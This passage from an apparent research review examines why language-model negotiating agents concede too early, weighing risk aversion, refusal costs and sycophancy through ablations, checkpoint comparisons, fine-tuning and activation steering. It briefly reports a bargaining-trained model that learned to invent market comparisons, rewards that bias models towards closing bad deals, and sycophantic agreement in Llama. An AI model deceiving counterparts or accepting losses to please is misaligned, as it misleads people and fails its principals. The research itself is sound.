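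GPT-5-mini is the most suggestive case, because its negotiations also became about 50% longer without messages. Its buyers may have been giving in to the sellers' messages and held out when there were none. Liang and Xu instead suggest that the model's sellers bargain more effectively when they can use language. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because it removed messages from both sides at once. Letting only the seller write messages, and then only the buyer, would help.

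Qwen3-Max's sellers gave up just as much of the surplus when no one could send them messages, so friendly or insistent messages cannot be the cause. The cause could still be a reluctance to refuse, since rejecting a price is also a refusal, or a habit of quoting cost plus a small margin.

Shah and colleagues found almost no effect of conversation in their house sale. When the parties could exchange only offers, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini again settled at the seller's minimum, although their prices had room to rise. The median price fell from $228,500 to $228,000 for GPT-4.1-nano and from $226,300 to $226,000 for o4-mini. Human pairs again settled at the midpoint.

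GPT-4o-mini showed no change in one experiment and the largest change in the other, so the difference must come from something about the tasks. Parties negotiating a house price have to agree on one number, while those negotiating Liang and Xu's supply contracts have much more to explain, misunderstand or calculate.

That is one reason why a change in the numbers-only version suggests that conversation affects the outcome but doesn't establish sycophancy. Messages can contain true or false claims about costs and demand, and a buyer that believes a false claim may be gullible rather than eager to please. Writing messages also gives a model without a separate reasoning step some room to work things out. In Liang and Xu's experiment, GPT-4o-mini's negotiations realised 84.6% of the possible joint gain with talk and 74.7% without it, so the restriction seems to have made the task harder. Overall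 agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, with no drop among the strongest models. Either a loss of goodwill or misunderstanding could explain the fall in agreement.

The words "buyer" and "seller" may themselves affect how models bargain, even when the parties exchange only numbers. Cosentino and colleagues found that sellers were more accommodating overall than buyers in their car negotiations. A buyer resembles a customer, whom an assistant may have learned to serve. Renaming the roles "party A" and "party B" would be an easy way to test this.

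### A warm manner and a soft price

An agent can be charming and still refuse to lower its price, so a polite transcript is not evidence of accommodation in the sense meant here. Politeness and accommodation can be measured separately in the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, where agents all running on GPT-4o-mini met in about 120,000 negotiations. GPT-4.5 rated how strongly each prompt emphasised warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness).

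Warm agents thanked their counterparts more and reached more deals. In negotiations with several terms, they also earned more points overall. But when only completed deals counted, they earned fewer points than cold agents, and dominant agents earned more.

Warm agents can close more deals and earn less per deal than cold agents without making any concessions. Suppose one counterpart is easygoing and will leave an agent $50, while another is touchy, will leave it only $10 and walks out on anyone rude. A cold agent closes only the first deal and averages $50 per deal. A warm agent closes both at those same prices, so it averages $30 per deal but earns $60 in total. Some of the warm agents' lower earnings per deal may therefore reflect difficult deals that colder agents lost.

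The warmth ratings also came from prompts that people had written freely, and a prompt that asks for friendliness may well ask for compromise too. The best-known exceptions show that the two can come apart. MIT Sloan describes an agent called Therapist 2.0, whose prompt said "You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist" but also told it to use what it learned to extract every drop of value. It reached deals and claimed value well. An agent with orders to be ruthless, The Art of the Deal, often ended with no deal because its opponents left. GPT-4o-mini is a chat model that has been through post-training, and its agents were nonetheless willing to walk away from an unpleasant counterpart. (Their instructions did say that they could.)

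Friendliness can be a sensible way for a risk-averse agent to protect itself. If rudeness makes a counterpart more likely to leave, a warm manner makes breakdown less likely and costs no money.

In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose that experimenters set an agent's warmth and dominance in advance, for instance at 50 out of 100 each, instead of rating them afterwards. They also suggest holding the agent's personality constant while varying whether its counterpart is a human or an AI. They caution that a step from 60 to 70 on such a scale may not change behaviour as much as a step from 70 to 80, and that results may differ between models.

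For early concession, the most useful version would script the counterpart's wording as well as its moves. Every model would receive the same offer of $45, with a stated 80% chance of $60 if it refused. The offer would appear once as a bare number, once with a friendly note, and once with a note saying how disappointed the seller would be by a refusal. Because the wording doesn't change the payoffs or the odds, a cautious model with square-root utility would accept all three offers, and a risk-neutral model with no refusal cost would reject all three. A model that rejected the bare number but accepted the offer with the note about disappointment would give up $3 on average, as if to spare the seller's feelings.

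## Comparing models before and after training

The experiments so far all take a finished model and change the situation it faces. To find out whether post-training makes models concede, a researcher can compare checkpoints, which are saved copies of one model from different stages of training. Suppose again that refusing an offer gives an 80% chance of $60 and a 20% chance of nothing. If the lowest offer the model accepts is $48 before post-training and $38.40 after, post-training has lowered its threshold by $9.60. Lotteries would then help show how much of that drop comes from caution.

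### Why the comparison is difficult

A base model, which has had only pretraining, continues whatever text it receives. Given a bargaining prompt, it may write the seller's next line or invent a second exercise. If it fails to name a price, that is not evidence about its attitude to risk.

One solution is to measure how probable a model finds each choice instead of asking it for an answer. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) did this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants. They calculated the probability each model gave to the choice the participant had made. The same method would work for bargaining. The transcript would describe the offer and the odds and stop just before the decision. If the model gives "accept" a probability of 30% and "reject" 20%, it favours acceptance by three to two.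 The researcher can then change the offer until the two words are equally likely, and that offer is the acceptance threshold.

A base model predicts what someone in a document like those it learned from would do, so its threshold reflects the negotiators in that text. Post-training gives the model a standard character, the assistant. Comparing checkpoints from before and after post-training therefore measures the effect of switching to that character together with any change in how well the model understands the task.

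The chat layout is another complication, as it was when Chen and colleagues compared base and post-trained Llama models on sycophancy. A researcher can separate its effect from that of training by testing the post-trained model both in plain text and in the chat layout. If the thresholds are $48 for the base model, $45 for the post-trained model in plain text and $38 for the same model in the chat layout, then only $3 of the $10 fall appears in plain text.

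Training also changes competence. A post-trained model may calculate better or predict the counterpart's next move more accurately, and either could move its threshold with no change in attitude. Final offers with a sure alternative reduce this problem because they require little calculation.

Binz and colleagues compared base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. In almost every pair, the post-trained model predicted people's choices less well than the base model. The average gap was small (0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions), but it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of Qwen. The result held across prompt formats, and the post-trained models' more predictable answers did not fully explain it.

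This shows that post-training changes how models choose, but it doesn't show whether they become more or less risk averse. People are usually somewhat risk averse, so a model could become less like them by becoming risk neutral or by becoming extremely cautious. Binz and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may replace human biases with textbook answers, which would move models towards risk neutrality. The best-known experiment on the question found a shift away from risk neutrality instead.

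### Fine-tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, tested whether ethical training makes a model more cautious. They mainly used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small model that had already had some post-training, so their experiment compares a model with some post-training to the same model with more.

The researchers fine-tuned four copies of the model, training each one further on a small set of examples. Three copies each learned from about 60 question-and-answer pairs on a single quality (harmlessness, helpfulness or honesty), and the fourth learned from all 178 pairs. In a typical harmlessness example, a user asks how to make a bomb and the assistant declines. The copies learned only by imitating good answers, not from human preferences.

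On test questions about the three values, the original model gave the ethical answer about half the time, and the combined copy did so at least 95% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues then gave each copy several standard tests of risk-taking, 100 times each. The table compares the original model with the combined copy.

| Task | Range | Original | Combined copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks | 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
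| Amount bet at a 33% chance of winning | $0 to $10 | $5.65 | $1.05 |
| The same bet with ten times the money | $0 to $100 | $58.75 | $0 |
| Choice among six gambles | 1 (safest) to 6 (riskiest) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Allocation to a share index fund rather than bonds | 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

The combined copy took less risk in every task. When the researchers asked the copies to describe themselves, all four always answered that they were risk averse. *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that the combined copy gave that answer 98% of the time, but that the harmlessness and helpfulness copies nearly always called themselves risk neutral. The two versions started from different Mistral models and worded the question differently, so the self-descriptions of the single-value copies depend on the starting model, the wording or both.

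The betting results are hard to convert into a degree of risk aversion. In the 2025 version, a bet had a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it. The average gain was about 16 cents per dollar, so a risk-neutral player should bet everything. But if a model assumes the winnings include the returned stake, the bet loses an average of about 18 cents per dollar, and a risk-neutral player should bet nothing. In the 2024 version, a bet had an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it, for an average gain of zero. Even a slightly risk-averse player should refuse that bet, so the fall in the average stake from $6.98 to $1.82 shows the direction of the change but gives little indication of its size.

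Ouyang and colleagues also told the models to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. The original model then put 7.23, 4.32 and 3.56 out of 10 into the share fund, respectively, while the combined copy put in 3.92, 3.43 and 3.61. In the betting task, the combined copy bet nothing under any of the instructions. The researchers conclude that the training created a caution that prompts cannot easily override. However, the combined copy did not invest less when told to be risk-averse than when told to be neutral, so it may instead have become worse at following instructions. The harmlessness copy did not show this resistance in the betting task. When told to be risk-loving, it bet $9.00, more than the original model's $8.16.

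The fine-tuning may also have had side effects. Mistral's score on a general intelligence test hardly changed, but its score on a sentiment test fell from 70% to 17%. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that pessimism may have added to its caution. Fine-tuning another copy on 178 ethically neutral examples would help show how much of the change came from the ethical content.

The researchers also had the models read companies' earnings calls and predict, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether each firm would raise its capital spending. The average forecast fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.001 for the combined copy. Because answers of "no information" counted as zero, the drop could reflect either extreme caution or a failure to make forecasts at all.

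Other models also showed the effect, but the evidence for them is thinner than for Mistral. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same examples. Across the five models, a 10% rise in the ethics score went with a 2–8% fall in risk-taking. The estimate uses hundreds of answers per model but relies on only five changes in ethics score, the largest of which was Mistral's. GPT-4o, which already gave the ethical answer more than 90% of the time, barely changed in ethics score or risk-taking. Among the 50 models tested without fine-tuning, those with better safety rankings tended to be more risk averse. However, in the two tasks for which the main analysis has published figures, the rankings explained less than a tenth of the variation.

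Other post-trained models show little or no risk aversion. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, had two small models choose between gambles and sure amounts. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct was almost exactly risk neutral about gains. Llama3-8B-Instruct was risk-seeking. By their estimate, it would value a 50% chance of $100 at about $57 if it weighed the odds correctly. Tak and colleagues found little risk aversion in Qwen3-4B.

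The conflict is only partial, because Liu and colleagues did not test their models before post-training, and the models may have been even more willing to take risks then. They also gave the models personas and stated each gamble's average payoff, which may have encouraged risk-neutral answers. Post-training therefore does not always leave a model risk averse, but it could still make a model more cautious than it was. The Mistral experiment is a good reason to measure risk attitudes before and after training, but it is an early result on a small model, so it is not enough to assume that current models became cautious in the same way.

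### Two routes from training to concession

If ethical training does raise risk aversion, the two main explanations for early concession are compatible, because the same training could be behind both. Three chains of cause and effect are possible:

- post-training → attitude to risk → acceptance threshold → early concession
- post-training → refusal cost → acceptance threshold → early concession
- post-training → skill at calculating and predicting → acceptance threshold → early concession

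Finding that post-training lowers the threshold would therefore not show that the model had become accommodating. Comparisons between models can mislead in the same way. Suppose heavier post-training makes models both more cautious and more sycophantic, but only the caution affects the prices they accept. The most sycophantic models will still tend to concede the most.

The six gambles in the Mistral experiment give a rough idea of how much caution alone might matter. Each gamble paid a low or a high amount with equal probability. The original model's average score of about 4 corresponds to the gamble that pays 16 or 52, which a player with square-root utility would choose. The combined copy's score of 2 corresponds to the gamble that pays 24 or 36, which a player would choose only with a more sharply curved utility function, such as −1/x.

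Suppose these two players are bargaining, and refusing an offer gives an 80% chance of $60 and a 20% chance of the $20 fallback. The threshold is $50.29 for the square-root player and $42.86 for the player with a utility of −1/x. If attitudes in lotteries carry over to bargaining, the fine-tuning would have cost the principal up to about $7 without making the model more agreeable. The calculation doesn't work if the fallback is zero, because the −1/x player would accept a single cent to avoid any risk of getting nothing.

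Training for a particular value could also push a model's agreeableness and risk aversion in opposite directions. The harmlessness examples teach it to decline requests, which might make it more willing to refuse a bad price but also more cautious about gambles. Helpfulness examples might do the reverse. Ouyang and colleagues did not have their models bargain, so this is speculation.

### Training a small model to bargain

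Another approach is to start with a finished assistant and test whether further training stops it from conceding. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* presents SocialRL, a method that rewards a model for the outcome of whole negotiations. Training started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model already post-trained as an assistant.

In one negotiation, the model was buying an item listed at $275 and had a private target of $209. Before the bargaining training, it opened at $209 and eventually accepted $275. Its score was zero, the same as if the talks had timed out. After training, it offered $150 and then $165, refused $250 and settled at $190.

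The buyers' average offers changed in the same way. The next table converts them into dollars for an item with this listing price and target. The model first learned to imitate example negotiations and then went through reinforcement learning.

| Stage | First offer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before bargaining training | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 |
| After imitation | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 |
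| After reinforcement learning as well | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 |

The final model still made concessions, and larger ones than the original buyer's, but it started so low that its fourth offer was about the same as the original buyer's first.

Some of the original buyer's weakness came from giving away information. It mentioned its target price in 53% of its messages, and imitation cut that figure to 1%. (The model also learned to invent market comparisons, which is a less welcome way to get a lower price.)

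Reinforcement learning could make a model both more courteous and less likely to concede too much. In a game in which two campers divide food, water and firewood, the original model was courteous in 16% of its messages and conceded too much in 17.3% of games. A copy trained only by imitation was courteous in 10% of its messages but conceded too much in 29.4% of games. A copy trained with reinforcement learning instead was courteous in 59% of its messages and conceded too much in 13.6% of games.

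Explicit refusals also rose with training, from at most 3% of the model's actions to about 14% in a game of dividing objects and 20% in a job negotiation. The original model may have had a tendency to avoid refusals, or it may have been unable to use them as a bargaining move.

The training's effect on other games suggests that a lack of skill was a large part of the problem. If the model had conceded because of a general wish to agree, reducing that wish in one game should have made it tougher in the others. Training on one price-haggling game raised its score in a second from 0.17 to 0.49, where 1 is the best possible result. But training it to schedule meetings lowered its score in the first haggling game from 0.32 to 0.17 and in the job negotiation from 0.48 to 0.31. The model had learned to hold out for better meeting times, but evidently not for better prices. This evidence is not decisive,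 because a tendency to accommodate could also be specific to a type of negotiation.

A separate experiment in the same work supports the skill explanation. The researchers trained the model on examples in which GPT-5.2 described what the counterpart wanted and what it would probably do next. The trained models predicted the counterpart's next move correctly about 30 percentage points more often, and those that predicted best also tended to get the best deals. How well they inferred the counterpart's preferences made little difference to their deals. A bargainer that foresees a better counter-offer has a good reason to refuse the current one, even if its attitude to risk and its reluctance to refuse have not changed.

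### Rewards that teach a model to close

Reinforcement learning can also make a model too willing to settle. Bergemann and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models to trade. The models first imitated artificial negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals they reached. Each model then negotiated repeatedly with a fixed opponent, and the training reinforced attempts that scored better than its other attempts at the same negotiation. After this second stage, the models reached more deals but lost some of the surplus they had gained.

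Bergemann and colleagues call this a deal-closing bias and trace it to the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and irrationally accepting. For example, if a reward gave zero for either walking away or making a loss-making deal, and a positive score for any profitable deal, accepting would never score lower than walking away. Training would then tend to make the model accept more often, including when it should walk away.

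The second stage rewarded only bargaining outcomes, with no human raters and no reward for politeness. The Qwen models may have learned to be agreeable earlier, but that alone would not explain why they became more likely to settle between the first stage and the second. A bias towards settlement can therefore come from training on bargaining outcomes alone. It could plausibly also arise in ordinary assistants if developers reward them for completing tasks and count any deal as a completed task.

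A reward can even make closing a deal valuable in itself. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 to sell in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*. The seller's score ran from 0 for the worst possible contract to 1 for the best, but ending without a deal scored −0.3. A seller that maximised this score would accept even the worst contract if it were the final offer.

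If a refusal leads to a contract worth 0.60 with a probability of 80% and to no deal otherwise, a risk-neutral seller trained on this reward should accept anything above

0.8 × 0.60 − 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.42

If ending without a deal scored zero, the threshold would be 0.48. Someone unaware of the penalty might conclude that the seller was risk averse or trying to please the buyer, although it was risk neutral and considered only its own score.

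Such a penalty does not always produce more deals. Tabacof and Joglekar report that with their standard training settings, the smallest model gained surplus but closed fewer deals, the opposite of the change in the Qwen models. Its overall score hardly changed, while the largest model's rose by 0.078. They trained each size only once at each setting, so these results may be partly due to chance.

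Training on outcomes can also produce polite phrases unrelated to generosity. When the researchers trained the smallest model ten times as aggressively, 53% of its turns began with "I appreciate", though politeness was not part of the reward. Its formatting had also broken down, so the phrase was probably a side effect of excessive training.

### Measuring both attitudes at each checkpoint

A decisive experiment would give the same model lotteries and negotiations after pretraining, after it learns to imitate good answers, and after it learns from human preferences. Olmo would suit this experiment because Binz and colleagues describe the family as fully open and reproducible. The lotteries would measure risk aversion, and the negotiations, with guaranteed odds and later offers, would measure the acceptance threshold in several conditions.

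The table shows how the threshold would change if the model was risk neutral before post-training and had no refusal cost. In the last three columns, the later offer is $60.

| What post-training changed | Final offer, sure $40 for refusing | $60 certain | 20% risk of $0 | 20% risk of $30 instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to risk (now square root) | $0 | $0 | −$9.60 | −$0.82 |
| Refusal cost (now $9.60) | −$9.60 | −$9.60 | −$9.60 | −$9.60 |
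| Belief about the risk (now 36%) | $0 | $0 | −$9.60 | −$4.80 |
| Milder caution and a refusal cost of $4 | −$4.00 | −$4.00 | −$9.60 | −$4.58 |

All four changes look the same when there is a 20% risk of getting nothing, but the other columns distinguish them. A loss of skill should also look different, because the model would make more inconsistent choices and do worse on comprehension questions.

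The experiment would also need several copies of the same model, each trained further in a different way. One could be trained on helpfulness examples, another on harmlessness examples and a third on the same amount of neutral text. A fourth could be trained to bargain for a reward that, if there is no deal, equals what the principal would receive. If only the helpfulness copy began to accept deals worth less than a sure alternative, that would be direct evidence for the training hypothesis.

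The last step is to block one of the routes from training to concession by changing the model's attitude to risk directly. Liu and colleagues propose a method that uses pairs of statements, such as one describing risky bets as thrilling and one expressing a preference for safer options. They train the model to make the chosen statement more likely relative to the other. A researcher could use this method on a post-trained model until its lottery choices matched those of the base model. Pairs of actual lottery choices would probably work better than statements, since a model trained on statements might learn to express a taste for risk and still choose the safe option.

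If the retrained model holds out for as much as the base model did, post-training probably lowered the threshold by making the model cautious. If it still accepts $31 when refusing would pay a guaranteed $40, caution was not the cause. The researcher has to check that retraining did not also change the model's sycophancy or ability to calculate, because either change could move the threshold.

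## Changing the model's internal activations

Researchers can use steering to change one trait of a model by altering its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. Steering is less drastic than retraining because it leaves the model's parameters and the prompt unchanged, and researchers can switch it off at any time.

### Adding a direction while the model runs

The researcher starts with two prompts that differ only in the trait. For accommodation, one might begin "You hate turning people down" and the other "You don't mind turning people down", with the same offer after each. The researcher runs the model on both, records the activations at the same layer, and subtracts one set from the other. Averaging the differences over many such pairs removes much of what is peculiar to one wording. The result is a direction, or steering vector, which the researcher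 adds to the activations while the model answers a neutral prompt:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector, α is the strength of the steering, and h′ is the altered list that the remaining layers receive. A positive α pushes the model towards the trait, and a negative α pushes the model away from it.

A real list has thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the activations are (2, 5, 1) under the accommodating prompt and (2, 1, 3) under the other, so v is (0, 4, −2). If a neutral prompt produces (2, 3, 2), steering with α = 0.5 changes that to (2, 5, 1), the same activations as under the accommodating prompt. Steering with α = −0.5 changes it to (2, 1, 3). The experimenter then measures the acceptance threshold with and without steering. Any consistent difference must come from the vector, because nothing else has changed.

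The vector may still contain more than the intended trait. Text about people who hate turning others down may also be about shy or apologetic people, and a plain difference of activations would include those traits too. One remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Each feature has its own direction and often a recognisable meaning, so the researcher can build v from only the features that track the trait. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) justifies this approach on the grounds that such a vector should be less entangled with unrelated attributes.

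### Steering one trait and testing the other

If caution and accommodation have separate mechanisms, steering one should leave the model's behavior largely unchanged in tasks that test the other. Suppose a model has both square-root utility and a refusal cost of $9.60. The table shows how it would behave in three tasks before and after steering. In the negotiation, refusing gives an 80% chance of $60 and a 20% chance of nothing.

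| Steering | Sure amount as good as an even chance of $100 | Threshold in the negotiation | Lowest final offer accepted if refusing pays $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25 | $28.80 | $30.40 |
| Removes risk aversion | $50 | $38.40 | $30.40 |
| Removes the refusal cost | $25 | $38.40 | $40.00 |
| Removes both | $50 | $48.00 | $40.00 |

The vectors in the second and third rows both raise the threshold in the negotiation by $9.60, so the lottery and the final offer are needed to tell them apart. The last row is harder to interpret, because a vector that changes every result may act on a mechanism common to both traits or may be a mixture of two vectors.

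Removing a trait is a better test of whether it causes early concession than adding it. Steering almost any model far enough towards caution should make it concede early, even if it had previously conceded only out of politeness. If the concessions stop when caution is removed, that is much better evidence that caution caused them.

A vector that leaves the lottery choices unchanged may just be too weak, so the researcher should first confirm that it works on its own task at a given steering strength α, then keep α fixed for the other task. Too much steering can make replies unusable, as happened to more than 30% of them at the highest strength in one experiment on a small Llama model.

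### A vector for generosity

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, came closest to running this test. They built a vector for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from a dictator game over $100, using two prompts that differed in one word, calling the model either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. Eight further pairs varied the sum and the wording. They kept only features that differed in the same direction in every pair, then chose the 2,048 most strongly linked to the contrast, or 0.024% of all features.

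The model gave away 49.1% of the money when the prompt called it generous, 22.1% when the prompt called it selfish and 46.4% when the prompt did neither. The word "generous" made little difference, so the vector mostly captures the effect of the word "selfish".

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the features affected the gift by copying the features' activity from the selfish run into the generous run. The average gift fell from 49.1% to 30.5%, about two-thirds of the way to the selfish level. Features that made words such as "zero", "half" and "split" more likely had a substantial effect on the gift. Features that promoted emotional words, including "sorry", "refuse" and "reluctant", had almost no effect. Because a dictator has nothing to refuse, this result is weak evidence against a refusal cost.

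The researchers then applied the same vector to other games. In the trust game, the model sent the other player 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered towards generosity, and 2.8% when steered away from it. Steering towards generosity also raised the model's offers in the ultimatum game and its contributions to a shared pot, while steering away from generosity lowered them.

A change in attitude to risk cannot easily explain this combination. Sending more in the trust game is riskier, since the other player may keep everything, whereas offering more in the ultimatum game is safer. Steering that only made the model more willing to take risks should have raised the amount it sent in the trust game and lowered its ultimatum offers.

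The responder's role is the most informative for early concession. Zhang and colleagues found that generosity steering raised the lowest offer the model would accept in that role. A model that cared more about the proposer's money, or was more reluctant to refuse, should have accepted lower offers. A stronger fairness norm would explain the increase, because it makes a player give more and demand more. The dictator results also fit a fairness norm, since stronger steering concentrated the gifts at an equal split rather than above it.

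In a negotiation, this vector might therefore soften a model's opening offers and raise its acceptance threshold. Despite its name, it would be a poor choice for testing accommodation.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the vector on a risk task, in which the model divides $100 between cash and an investment that is equally likely to double or become worthless. An earlier version of the paper calls the result consistent with evidence that preferences in different economic domains can be correlated, which implies that the vector changed these choices too. The paper plots the result but does not state the direction or size of the change.

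Even a large change would be hard to interpret, because the investment has an average gain of zero, like one of the bets Ouyang and colleagues gave Mistral. If a successful investment paid two and a half times the stake, a risk-neutral player would invest the full $100 and one with square-root utility would invest $33.33. The experimenter could then convert a change in the amount invested into a change in risk aversion.

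The vector may simply pull answers towards half of whatever sum the prompt mentions, which would also explain all these results. Zhang and colleagues tested for a general effect on numbers by steering the model on three arithmetic puzzles, and its answers hardly changed. But none of the puzzles involved dividing a sum. A better check would be to ask the model to divide $100 between two of its own accounts that pay different rates of interest. Generosity has no bearing on that choice, so if steering moved the answer towards $50 in each, that would reveal a pull towards half.

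### Moving the point at which a model takes a gamble

The most detailed work on steering attitudes to risk in a larger model is *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, by Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026). They offered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a choice between a guaranteed 50 tokens and an even chance of winning a prize, which they varied from 10 to 180 tokens. A risk-neutral player switches to the gamble when the prize passes 100, and a player with square-root utility waits until it passes 200. The model switched at around 125, so it was only mildly risk averse.

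If that attitude carried over to bargaining, it would explain only a small concession. If the model's utility is a power of the amount, a switch at 125 implies an exponent of about 0.76. When refusing gives an 80% chance of $60, the model would then accept as little as about $44.70, compared with $48 for a risk-neutral bargainer.

Fan and colleagues first steered the model by strengthening two features related to risk. With moderate steering, the model started taking the gamble at a prize of about 75 tokens, and stronger steering lowered this to 65–70. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the model is about to choose the gamble, and used its weights as the steering vector. This let them set the switching point almost anywhere from 30 to 200 tokens, missing their target by about 2 tokens on average.

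Prompting gave much less control. Describing the agent as "barely" inclined to take risks had no effect, while "slightly" made it take the gamble for a prize of only 20 or 25 tokens. In separate runs, the prompt included six worked examples of other choices. The prize at which the model switched to the gamble stayed between 97 and 101 tokens, whether none or all of the examples took the risk. Asking the model to reason before answering made it more cautious, and it switched at about 140 tokens.

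These steering and prompting results are not quite comparable, because the runs with worked examples used a different setup, in which the model answered in free text and ran at higher numerical precision. Fan and colleagues describe a switch at 97–101 tokens in that setup as indistinguishable from the baseline, so the unsteered model must have been close to risk neutral. In the other setup, the same model was mildly cautious with the same lottery. A study of bargaining would therefore need to measure lottery choices and concessions in the same setup.

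Risk-seeking cannot explain some of the steered choices. When the prize is 30 tokens, the gamble pays 30 or nothing and the alternative is a certain 50, so the gamble always pays less. The prompt called the answers "Safe Option" and "Risky Option", so strong steering may have pushed the model towards the word "risky" whatever the payoffs. Neutral labels would help to rule this out.

The probe may also have learned to recognise large prizes rather than an attitude to risk. Fan and colleagues trained it on the unsteered model's choices across many prizes, and the model mostly took the gamble when the prize was large. Steering along the probe's direction would then make the model act as if the gamble paid more, and in a negotiation it might make the model expect a better later offer. That would raise the threshold by changing the model's beliefs, without changing its attitude to risk. Training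 the probe only on prizes near the switching point, where the model takes the gamble only some of the time, would reduce the problem.

One of the ten most active features in the lottery was labelled as the assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request, which hints at a connection between caution and safety training. A feature can be active without affecting the answer, and automatic labels are often wrong, but a researcher could easily suppress this feature and see whether the model took more gambles. If it did, that would support the idea that harmlessness training makes models more cautious with money.

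Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, compared ways of building a risk vector for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The most obvious method, contrasting the activations for words such as "danger" and "gamble" with those for words such as "safety" and "guarantee", had little effect on the model's choices. A model's representation of the word "risk" therefore evidently differs from its tendency to take risks.

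A vector based on the model's own choices worked much better. The researchers had the model choose between pairs of gambles 3,000 times. After each choice, they kept the preferred gamble and replaced the other with a new random one, so gambles the model chose came up more often. They then recorded the model's activations as it judged how appealing each gamble was, and fitted a regression to predict its preferences from them. They used the regression's coefficients as the steering vector. Adding the vector made the model choose risky options more often, and subtracting it made the model choose them less often.

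Beyond money, the vector also changed the model's ratings of how risky 150 real-life activities were, and some of its moral language. With the vector added, the model described stealing a cable TV connection as "a slightly more minor offense" than other kinds of theft. This breadth might be useful to someone who wants a generally bolder model. It is a drawback in a test meant to change one trait, because a model that treats theft as less serious may also give less weight to disappointing a seller.

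Zhu, Yan and Griffiths did not test bargaining, but one of their gambles, a choice between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, could easily be turned into a negotiation. A counterpart would offer $3,000, and the prompt would state that refusing gives an 80% chance of $4,000 and otherwise nothing. If the vector changed the model's choice in the gamble but not its answer to the counterpart, something other than risk aversion would probably explain the concession.

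### When accepting counts as altruism

Fan and colleagues also steered the same Llama model as the responder in an ultimatum game over 100 tokens. They trained a probe on its answers, labelling accepted offers "high altruism" and rejected offers "low altruism". This labelling is hard to defend, because a purely selfish responder would accept any positive offer and so count as the most altruistic player.

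Their interpretation of the baseline has the same problem. The unsteered model began to accept offers at about 30 tokens, which they describe as slightly more altruistic than a perfectly rational person. But when the model refused an offer of 20, it gave up 20 tokens to deny the proposer 80, which looks more like a fairness norm or a habit copied from human players than altruism.

The probe may have detected a wish to help the proposer, self-interest, a reluctance to refuse or, once again, just the size of the offer. Strong steering raised the acceptance threshold to as high as 60 tokens, so the model turned down an equal split and got nothing. Neither selfishness nor a dislike of inequality would lead to that choice. The vector may have directly made the answer "reject" more likely.

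Prompting worked much better here than in the lottery. The model's threshold was about 40 tokens when the responder accepted the offer in none of the six worked examples, and about 10 when the responder accepted in all six. Since a few examples in the prompt can change a responder's threshold, changing it is no evidence that a researcher has found the mechanism behind it.

A sure payment for refusing would make the label easier to defend. Fan and colleagues had a vector for each game in the same model, so they could also have tested the risk vector on the responder and the "altruism" vector on the lottery, but they do not report doing so.

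### Steering against agreement in general

Steering against sycophancy can remove accommodation, but it may remove too much. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a vector computed as the difference between the model's average activations before agreeing replies and before disagreeing ones. The test used both sides of each topic, because a model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is going along with the user, while one that agrees that the Earth is round but not that it is flat is reporting a fact.

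Without steering, the model agreed with the user more than 90% of the time, both on sycophantic topics and when the user stated a correct fact. Steering cut sycophantic agreement by 89%, but it also cut agreement with correct facts by 14%, so its effect was not limited to sycophancy. A random vector produced only a small difference between the two kinds of agreement, so the larger drop in sycophantic agreement was not just the result of disturbing the model.

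The model represented the two kinds of agreement in largely separate parts of its activation space, but the vector overlapped almost equally with both. A simple vector may therefore fail to separate them even when a researcher can detect the difference in the activations. Features from a sparse autoencoder or changes to individual attention heads might separate them better, but the experiment did not include these methods.

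At half the strength, the vector reduced agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70% under a neutral prompt, but by only 3% when the prompt told the model to act as a casual friend. A purchasing agent's prompt is probably closer to the neutral one, so the vector might make such an agent reject good offers along with bad ones.

This could easily mislead a bargaining experiment. If a vector made a model say "no" more often, the model would hold out for more even if it had conceded purely out of caution, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it had been accommodating. The experimenter can check for this in two ways. One is to offer the steered model $90 now when the most it could get later is $60, which it should still accept. The other is to reword the decision as "Do you want to wait for the later offer?", so that holding out means saying "yes". If the steered model now waits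 less often than it did without steering, the vector has made it less ready to say "yes", and the earlier result is not evidence about accommodation.

The vector also had a much weaker effect in another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, where it lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%. So if one vector fails to change a model's concessions, accommodation may still play a part in them.

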